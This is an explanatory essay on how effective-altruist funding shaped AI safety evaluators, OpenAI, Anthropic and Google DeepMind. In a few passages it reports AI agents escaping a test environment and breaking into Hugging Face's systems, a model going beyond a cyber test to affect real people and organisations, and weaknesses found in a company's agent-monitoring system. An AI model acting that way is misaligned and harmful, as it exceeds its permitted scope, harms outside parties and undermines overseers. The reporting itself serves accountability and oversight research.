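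In November 2025 Coefficient gave Redwood $36.6 million, enough for more than twelve years at the 2024 rate, so Coefficient presumably expected Redwood to grow a lot. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to investigate. TNW reports that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR now lists Greenblatt among its own staff. In October the two groups also reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, after one employee from each spent three weeks attacking it.

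Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defended this use of philanthropy. He told the news site Semafor, which TNW cites, that government would not move as fast and that the labs should not regulate themselves. His argument is reasonable up to a point, but it also makes Redwood the clearest current case of dependence. Redwood's recent accounts show no sign that anyone else would cover its costs if Coefficient stopped paying.

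Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which started in 2023 under the legal umbrella of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in EA. Open Philanthropy was an early funder. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had Apollo test models before release. FAR.AI, which Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded in 2022, also got its early funding from EA-linked grantmakers. It does its own research on how AI systems fail and has tested safeguards for OpenAI.

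The Center for AI Safety, founded by Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, mainly writes benchmarks that developers can run themselves. It also organised the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy provided nearly half of the center's operating revenue between 2022 and 2023. FTX's foundation gave it another $6.5 million before the exchange collapsed.

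Epoch AI started in 2022, also under Rethink Priorities, with Jaime Sevilla as director and Open Philanthropy as its main funder. It tracks trends in AI and measures what models can do. In late 2024 it published FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and only afterwards disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and answers. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI's funding, rather than EA money, made FrontierMath less credible as a test of OpenAI's models.

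| Group | Early funders | Later support | Developers involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Open Philanthropy, through METR's parent | Many foundations, individuals and public bodies; $13.6 million revenue in 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon |
| Redwood Research | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving: $36.6 million in November 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy and other EA-linked donors | Mostly grants, as of 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
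| FAR.AI | EA-linked grantmakers | Mostly grants, as of 2025 | OpenAI |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy and FTX's foundation | Nearly half from Open Philanthropy in 2022–23 | Developers run its benchmarks themselves |
| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy and paid work, as of 2025 | OpenAI |

EA-linked donors funded all six groups near the start (first column), and some of those groups might not exist without them. Later funding (second column) varies more, but only METR and Redwood have figures recent enough to show much about their current funding. Of the two, only METR has diversified its funding.

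### Governments, RAND and commercial testers

An outside tester can run entirely on taxes, as the UK AI Security Institute does. Britain announced it as a taskforce in 2023, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all let it test their models.

The institute can get very deep access to models. In 2026 it tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could attack computer systems, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it did for all its cyber tests at the time, and has since stopped doing so. It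 published its own report in August, although the episode embarrassed it as well as Anthropic.

The institute gets no money from EA donors, but some of its people and early partners have EA ties. The taskforce's first partners in 2023 included METR's predecessor, the Center for AI Safety, and the security company Trail of Bits. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford group with EA funding, and then worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI before that. Britain had the money and authority to start testing quickly, and EA-funded groups already had some of the necessary skills. Britain might well have built the same institute without those groups, but more slowly.

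Its American counterpart opened at the National Institute of Standards and Technology with only $10 million, and Christiano became its head of AI safety in 2024. That year the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Berger told Semafor that both institutes have had trouble keeping staff, even with government funding.

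RAND is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million in 2023, about 5% of its yearly income. Most of the rest came from American government agencies. Losing EA donors would barely affect RAND as a whole, but it would noticeably affect its AI work, which receives most of their money.

Commercial testers have different ties. The security company Gray Swan came out of Carnegie Mellon University, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also held a stake in Gray Swan until 2024, when he gave it up after critics objected that he was promoting a law that might bring the company business. Anthropic now uses the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators, and since December 2025 the two have run a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture has no evident connection to EA, but it has a commercial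 interest in Claude's success.

Lack of experience with severe risks is another weakness. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many existing evaluations take a "performance-only view" and leave out, for instance, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies. Excluding everyone with ties to EA or to a developer would leave these critics few experienced candidates.

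### The dispute over METR and Anthropic

The argument became more urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and named METR as an example. He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

The fullest criticism came from SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not, noting that METR had only about 35 employees and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The article also described links between METR's funding and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married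 to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspected that Coefficient had intended the RAND money for METR from the start, but admitted having no proof.

The $10 million RAND grant is significant whatever Coefficient intended, because it equals about three quarters of METR's 2025 revenue. It also shows that METR has moved away from EA money less than its long list of donors suggests.

The argument about the shares is weaker. The shares could bias a review only if the donors cared about Anthropic's share price, Coefficient and RAND both passed that preference on, and METR gave in to it. Gyges offers no evidence that any of this happened. But any grantee that hopes for money from Anthropic's staff has a reason to go easy on the company, even without being told to. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the EA Forum, applies that worry to the organisations meant to oversee AI companies. METR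 bans gifts from the companies' employees, but the ban may not cover money that they give to a pooled fund whose managers then choose to fund METR.

Jaan Tallinn is a much more direct link of the same kind. He led Anthropic's first big investment round and is the main funder of SaferAI, which grades AI companies on their safety practices. Anthropic consistently ranks first, which looks like favoritism, but SaferAI has also repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5.

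Gyges's complaint about free use of models deserves more attention than the shares, because the company under review provides this benefit directly. METR uses a great deal of this access, which has a market price. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR could presumably pay for some of its access, but that would leave less money for its other work. Accountants take fees from the companies they audit, which METR refuses to do, but accountants' rules forbid some of the personal ties that METR admits to.

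METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Axios reported that one lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to join METR. These ties owe more to the small size of the field than to any current grant, so replacing the donors would not remove them.

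A month after Gyges's article, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They guessed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

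That review is good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that money and friendship have no effect, since METR still agreed with the conclusion that mattered most to the company. A reviewer under pressure might criticise the method but accept the conclusion, and so might an independent reviewer if the conclusion was correct. Comparing METR's reviews with those of an evaluator that has the same access but different donors would be a better test of their influence.

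METR went further on 5 November, when its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold by July. Anthropic had set the threshold to give early warning that AI was speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

By then, six METR employees were working at Anthropic with company equipment and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto but kept the right to redact certain categories of sensitive information and to decide what belongs in them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had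 found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

That explanation may be sincere, but readers still have to trust METR's account of evidence they cannot see. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has a related objection to calling such work verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the science of measuring the risk of losing control is still "nascent" and that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute.

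Anthropic has said that by 15 December it will propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including with funding. Public money could remove Coefficient from the chain that Gyges described. Evaluators would still need the company's consent to enter and to publish, unless the law also gave them the right to do both.

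## Did effective altruist money make OpenAI and Anthropic possible?

EA donors also funded OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind much of the American lead in frontier safety work, in their early years. If neither company would exist without that money, EA explains a large part of Western safety work, however little of their capital it provides today. OpenAI would almost certainly have started anyway. Anthropic probably would have too, but it would have struggled to replace the half billion dollars it got from FTX in 2022.

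### OpenAI's donors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Altman and Musk worried that Google, which had bought the British lab DeepMind in 2014, would end up controlling the most powerful AI. In a May 2015 email that came out in a later lawsuit, Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Both men had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so they knew ideas from the circles around EA before OpenAI received any EA grant.

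At its launch, OpenAI said its backers had committed $1 billion. They included Musk, Altman, the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI later reported receiving only about $130 million in donations from all sources, including less than $45 million from Musk.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists the same grant. The grant was about 23% of all the donations OpenAI received, but it mattered more at the time, because OpenAI was spending only about $30 million a year and each annual payment of $10 million covered roughly a third of that.

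OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, because it wanted a close partnership with one of the few organisations it thought might build world-changing AI. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" that partnership. It also noted that OpenAI had significant income from other sources, which suggests that Open Philanthropy did not think OpenAI needed the grant to survive.

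The most direct testimony about what would have happened without the grant comes from a commenter in *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, a discussion on the EA Forum. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, the commenter gave "effectively 0%" probability to OpenAI not starting up. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit arm before 2019, or that its other backers would have given more. Someone with that access may be inclined to defend the grant, but OpenAI had been running for more than a year before the grant, which supports the main point. If the commenter is right about the rest, the money mainly let OpenAI remain a pure nonprofit for a little longer.

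Another commenter asked whether OpenAI would have impressed Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, before OpenAI's money ran out. The commenter compared research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with perhaps a 1% chance that each ball is a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough in *n* draws is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 draws and 73% for 130. On these invented odds, the grant would have raised OpenAI's chances by about ten percentage points. But if the original backers would have paid the full $1 billion when asked, the chance was already close to 100% and the grant added almost nothing.

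The backers had paid at most about a tenth of their pledge, and Musk left the board in 2018, so the rest may not have been available. A commenter who had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, argued more convincingly that OpenAI could have replaced the grant by raising another $30 million, at any valuation, which is far easier than raising $1 billion. Investors had kept funding Vicarious because of its story and modest technical milestones. OpenAI had a stronger team than most start-ups, so it could probably have raised money the same way. The grant may have contributed a little to OpenAI's later success, but it had nothing to do with the founding.

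### Anthropic's first two rounds

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. That May, Anthropic raised $124 million in its Series A, its first large sale of shares. Tallinn led the round, joined by Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder with roots in EA. Anthropic did not publish how much each invested, but a lead investor usually pays the most, so EA-linked investors probably supplied most of the money.

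Anthropic's Series B followed in April 2022 and raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX and at the time the best-known effective altruist in business, led the round. FTX put in about $500 million, or 86% of the total. Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues also invested, so the EA-linked share was higher and may have been close to 100%.

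| Capital | EA-linked | Total | EA-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations to OpenAI | $30 million | about $130 million | about 23% |
| Anthropic Series A, 2021 | not published | $124 million | probably most |
| Anthropic Series B, 2022 | at least $500 million | $580 million | at least 86% |
| Both Anthropic rounds | $500–704 million | $704 million | 71–100% |
| All Anthropic capital before flotation | $500–704 million | $141 billion | 0.4–0.5% |

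The last row uses a total from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's IPO filing. *Anthropic stock*, a page on the private-share marketplace Forge, lists a lower total of $118 billion, which would raise the EA-linked share to 0.6% at most. EA-linked people may also have invested in later rounds, but they would have needed to spend several billion dollars to change the share much.

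Neither the 71% nor the 0.5% is a good measure of how much the money mattered. The 0.5% understates it because Anthropic has spent little of its later capital. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so since 2021 it had spent only about $10 billion more than it earned. The first two rounds equal about 7% of that $10 billion, and they came when the company had no product to sell. The 71% doesn't show whether anyone else would have provided the money.

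Little of this money gives EA donors influence over Anthropic today. After FTX went bankrupt, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and the exchange's administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The stake would now be worth billions, but even $10 billion would be less than 1% of the company. Tallinn also appears to have kept shares, since *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among the early investors who stood to gain from an IPO.

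Amazon and Google are much larger owners. They hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to the final prospectus, and none of their shares has voting rights (Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Each of the seven founders holds about 240 million shares, and together they own about an eighth of the stock (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). No venture capital firm has more than 5%. The IPO sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic (2026)), for about 130 times what the first two rounds raised.

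### Could ordinary investors have replaced the money?

Anthropic's founders probably could have raised the 2021 round without effective altruist money. Venture capital was plentiful that year, and the founders included some of the people behind GPT-3, the most impressive language model of the time. Other new companies that trained large models soon raised similar sums from ordinary investors. Cohere raised $125 million in February 2022 in a round led by the investment firm Tiger Global, and Inflection raised $225 million that spring. Such investors were less likely to back a company that put safety research ahead of a product, so Anthropic might have had to accept less money or promise a product sooner.

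Anthropic's 2022 round was more than twice the size of Inflection's, and it closed as technology shares were falling and investors were becoming cautious. Adept, founded by researchers from Google and OpenAI, raised $65 million in April, about a ninth as much as Anthropic's round.

FTX's money was hard to replace for only about a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and investors rushed to back anyone who could build something similar. Around the start of 2023, Google paid about $300 million for roughly a tenth of Anthropic. The venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round in May, and in September Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion. Without FTX's money, Anthropic would probably have survived on the Series A and a smaller second round. But it would have had less computing power to train its first models, and so less to show Google and Amazon. Leading AI companies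 attract the best staff and the most capital, so that year could have decided whether Anthropic reached the frontier.

Anthropic could more easily have found other investors to accept the terms than to supply the sum. Most venture investors want votes or a board seat, and might have resisted a company that reserved the right to put its mission before profit. Yet Spark invested while Anthropic was setting up a trust that could choose directors, and Amazon and Google have since invested tens of billions of dollars in non-voting shares. Ordinary investors will evidently accept unusual terms if they badly want a stake in the company. It is much less clear that they would have done so in April 2022.

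### Did the money buy control?

Effective altruist money bought one seat on OpenAI's board, though "bought" may be too strong. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a 2017 blog post by Benjamin Ross Hoffman, questioned the $30 million price. But a commenter in the EA Forum discussion recalled that Altman had been happy for Open Philanthropy to join and would not have minded if it had declined. Giving a seat to a major early backer was normal. Karnofsky, who took the seat, planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. The same commenter said that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the leaders' minds, but conceded that it is hard to prove what any one director changed.

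Karnofsky left the board in 2021. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision. Two of them had EA ties. Helen Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. They could not have removed Altman by themselves. The other two were Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora.

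Altman was back within four days. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that employees revolted, investors applied huge pressure, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to go to Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI some $13 billion but had no board seat. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, and did not find that safety concerns had caused it.

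So the episode is poor evidence that EA donors controlled OpenAI or used such control to make it safer. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive because OpenAI's founders had made it a nonprofit, well before Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. But the board could not use that power against staff who were free to leave and a partner that supplied the computers. The grant, long since spent, gave Open Philanthropy no influence over the staff or the partner.

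Anthropic's early investors got modest rights. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on the board until 2024, and Moskovitz was a board observer, who could attend meetings but not vote. Bankman-Fried, who invested the most, received non-voting shares and no board seat.

Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because they wanted a safeguard that did not depend on investors. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Shareholders elect the other three, but the founders decide those elections because a company they own holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote.

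EA people had a strong presence on the Trust at first. The five original trustees included Christiano and Zach Robinson, who ran an EA umbrella charity at the time, and the other three had worked at or led organisations that EA donors supported. But Anthropic's board picked them, and the trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote. No early investor has a right to appoint anyone. Two of the directors the Trust has chosen, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, are technology executives with no obvious EA background. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also points out that the founders can overrule it if Anthropic's employees side with them.

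Only Anthropic's founders, staff and trustees could therefore stop it from doing something dangerous. EA money gave the founders time to design this arrangement while nobody powerful objected. That was a real contribution, but a smaller one than control would have been. The arrangement has not yet faced a crisis like OpenAI's.

### Did the money speed up the race?

Some critics think EA donors would have done more for safety by keeping their money. Their case has four premises:

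1. EA money made at least one of these companies bigger or faster than it would otherwise have been.
2. That company brought powerful AI closer, through its own research or by provoking its rivals.
3. Safety research takes time, so bringing powerful AI closer raises the risk of catastrophe.
4. The company's safety work does not make up for the lost time.

ChatGPT is the best evidence for the second premise, because it pushed Google to rush out a chatbot. Anthropic's case is more mixed. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI started one a few months later with ChatGPT. Anthropic has since become one of the fastest-moving companies in that race. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan in its S-1, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it.

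Even some of the donors support the third premise. Karnofsky has said that, all else equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. Moskovitz told The New York Times that he and Tuna invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI. Outside the movement, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, attacks the idea that the "good guys" must control a dangerous technology. Shultz objects less to speed than to what Shultz sees as effective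 altruists' arrogance in assuming that they know better than everyone else what the future needs.

Anthropic's defenders reply that others would have built the same systems with less care. Dario Amodei calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible developer raises the standard for the whole industry. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that this works far better from the frontier than from behind it. He listed steps Anthropic had taken to its own disadvantage, such as supporting California's law on frontier AI, blocking a wide range of biological questions and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. The critic's complaints included that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended that change as necessary flexibility.

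The reply's strongest point is that powerful AI would have been built anyway. Google had the researchers, the computers and the money, and OpenAI was already at work when Anthropic began. The reply is weaker on timing, because powerful AI could still have arrived a year or two later, and that delay would be enough to support the third premise. The reply also doesn't show that Anthropic changed its rivals more by example than by competing with them.

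If other investors would have replaced the effective altruist money within months, it caused little acceleration and little safety work. That is probably true for OpenAI. FTX's $500 million was much harder to replace, so it deserves more of both the credit for Anthropic's safety research and the blame for any acceleration. Whether the credit outweighs the blame depends on the fourth premise, and nobody has a good way to measure how many months of warning a safety team is worth.

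## Where did Google DeepMind's concern with safety come from?

Google DeepMind is older than OpenAI, Anthropic and any effective altruist funding for AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023. Since effective altruism was no older than DeepMind, any early influence must have come from the rationalist community, and the best evidence of that influence concerns Legg.

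### Legg before DeepMind

Legg, a New Zealander, trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies. In those years he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, a forecast he still held when TIME profiled him in 2023. He took the idea seriously enough to start a PhD in Switzerland in 2003. He had worked for the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and the two popularised the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a human can. Goertzel later worked with Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, so Legg may have heard its arguments early.

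Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that learns to act as well as any general agent could. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, used the same theory to define intelligence. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. The formula does not require the rewards to be good for anyone. A machine could score very highly and still pursue a goal disastrous for people, so anyone who accepts the definition has a reason to worry about such a machine's goals.

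Legg took up that worry in his last chapter. A superintelligent machine would have close to absolute power, he wrote, and "power amplifies intention". He wanted serious work on the problem to start before such machines looked likely, because ethical debate had usually lagged behind technology.

The chapter also shows whom he had been reading. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the "premier organisation" for the safe development of powerful AI, and described Yudkowsky's writing on "Friendly AI", though he noted that none of it had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. He also named Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees and the computer scientist Bill Joy as people outside the institute who had warned of the dangers.

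Rationalists paid for almost none of this work. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded Legg's PhD research and then gave him a postdoctoral grant. The institute's Canadian counterpart awarded him a $10,000 prize after he finished, according to *Machine Super Intelligence* (estropico, 2009), a notice for a talk he gave in London that autumn.

Legg gave the talk on Halloween to an audience of 50, and Wood (2009) wrote it up two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg predicted that many groups would be able to build brain-like AGI by the early 2020s, because cheap computers would be powerful enough and researchers would understand well enough how the brain learns. Some groups would get promising results and gain access to supercomputers. Superintelligence might then appear suddenly, while there was still "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

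In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked about the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. But he disagreed with the institute about what to do. Yudkowsky wanted a theory of safe AI before anyone built human-level AI, while Legg thought abstract analysis would be very shaky until researchers knew how such a system would work.

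### Thiel, Tallinn and the Singularity Summit

Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where both were researchers. They sought funding for their company from the investor Peter Thiel, who also paid for the Singularity Summit, an annual conference. Yudkowsky hosted it, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people.

Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation. An Economist long read, *DeepMind and Google*, describes the lecture he gave at the 2010 summit as an "alibi" for getting a minute with Thiel. He talked about neuroscience and argued that AI researchers should copy how the brain replays experiences during sleep to extract general principles.

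Hassabis approached Thiel at a party at Thiel's home. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, he talked about how the bishop and the knight have different strengths but the same nominal value. Thiel agreed to meet DeepMind's three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to a New York Times account relayed by Business Insider.

Thiel was not an effective altruist, and safety does not seem to have been his reason for investing. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, reports that Thiel liked the company partly because it was a contrarian bet. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he found it too expensive and too mainstream.

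Jaan Tallinn is a clearer case of rationalist money. Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded him that AI was dangerous. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) records that by August 2011 he was telling physicists at a conference in Copenhagen that superhuman AI would wipe people out. Tallinn has said that he missed DeepMind's first funding round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. At the reported sale price of $400 million, that stake was worth about $4 million.

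Tallinn's money was replaceable, since Elon Musk and others also invested, but Thiel's would have been harder to replace. In 2010 most researchers still dismissed the idea of human-level AI, and few investors would have backed a company whose stated aim was to build it. Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, which suggests he had few other investors to approach. Without the summit, DeepMind might have started smaller or later.

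### Where did the founders get the idea?

Rationalists may have given DeepMind's founders their concern about safety, or they may only have supplied introductions and money to founders who were already concerned. Both groups may also have taken the idea from older writers, such as the mathematician I. J. Good. The founders differed enough that no single explanation fits them all.

The case that rationalists supplied the idea rests on Legg's thesis and his Halloween talk. By 2009 he was using Yudkowsky's vocabulary and treating the lack of a theory of Friendly AI as the main problem. But the thesis and the talk both date from at least five years after he decided that human-level AI was coming. They show that he knew and respected the institute's work, but not that it was what first alarmed him. Joy and Rees had both published their warnings by 2003 without relying on Yudkowsky.

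Good's influence is also visible in Legg's thesis, which quotes the 1965 passage in which Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Good ended the passage by calling the first such machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Legg's quotation stops before that condition. He therefore credited Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion but not with the problem of control, and he referred readers to the Singularity Institute for work on control. The citation does not show how Legg found the passage, and he could have come across Good's work through Kurzweil or Yudkowsky.

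Hassabis fits the second account best. Mallaby writes that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd", and he treated its conference as a way to reach an investor. But he shared that crowd's assumption that AI would be safest if a single project built it, an outcome Bostrom called a "singleton". Hassabis imagined elite scientists working together in seclusion, which Mallaby compares to the Manhattan Project and to the space station in the novel *Ender's Game*.

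Legg would probably have expected and feared superintelligence even without Yudkowsky's writing. It is less certain that he would have seen safety as a technical field that needed its own researchers years before such machines existed, because in 2008 hardly anyone outside Yudkowsky's circle was arguing for that. The rationalists therefore deserve some credit for DeepMind's early interest in safety research, but effective altruism deserves almost none, because it had neither money nor a programme for AI at the time.

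### The ethics board

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google on the condition that Google set up an AI ethics board, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*. Suleyman pressed Google hardest for the board. Hassabis had turned down a larger offer from Facebook after deciding that Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The founders therefore cared enough about the future of the technology to bargain over it a year before Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant.

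The board achieved little. Google never published a list of its members. Musk and Reid Hoffman attended a meeting in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Both men backed OpenAI that December, and Hassabis felt that they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then double-crossed him. DeepMind's founders later negotiated with Google for more independence, but the talks ended without a deal in 2021. Legg now leads DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, but it is an internal body that gets its authority from Google.

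A dispute in 2026 showed how little remained of the founders' conditions. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that Google agreed to let the American Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. It describes this as exactly what Hassabis's conditions for selling the company were meant to prevent. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent months asking senior people to defend its earlier commitment against such weapons. Turner wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that nearly all of them declined. Weapons policy is not frontier safety work in the narrow sense, but any safety promise that only the owner can enforce would have the same weakness.

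### The safety team

DeepMind began assembling a dedicated technical safety team around 2016, and its early members came from two overlapping circles. One was the circle around Hutter, which included Laurent Orseau, whom Legg had thanked in his thesis eight years earlier, and Jan Leike, who had been Hutter's doctoral student.

The other circle studied existential risk. Leike had held a fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed and EA donors helped fund until it closed in 2024. Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the institute, wrote an early safety paper on how to keep a learning system from resisting human attempts to interrupt it. Victoria Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others. These people would count as EA-linked only in the loose sense, and some had the technical background to join DeepMind even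 if EA had not existed.

The present AGI Safety and Alignment Team grew out of two earlier alignment teams. In early 2025 Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led it, with Legg as executive sponsor, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*. Dafoe had run the Future of Humanity Institute's work on AI governance. Shah and Dragan had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy helped to launch in 2016. So at least three of the four leaders had loose EA ties.

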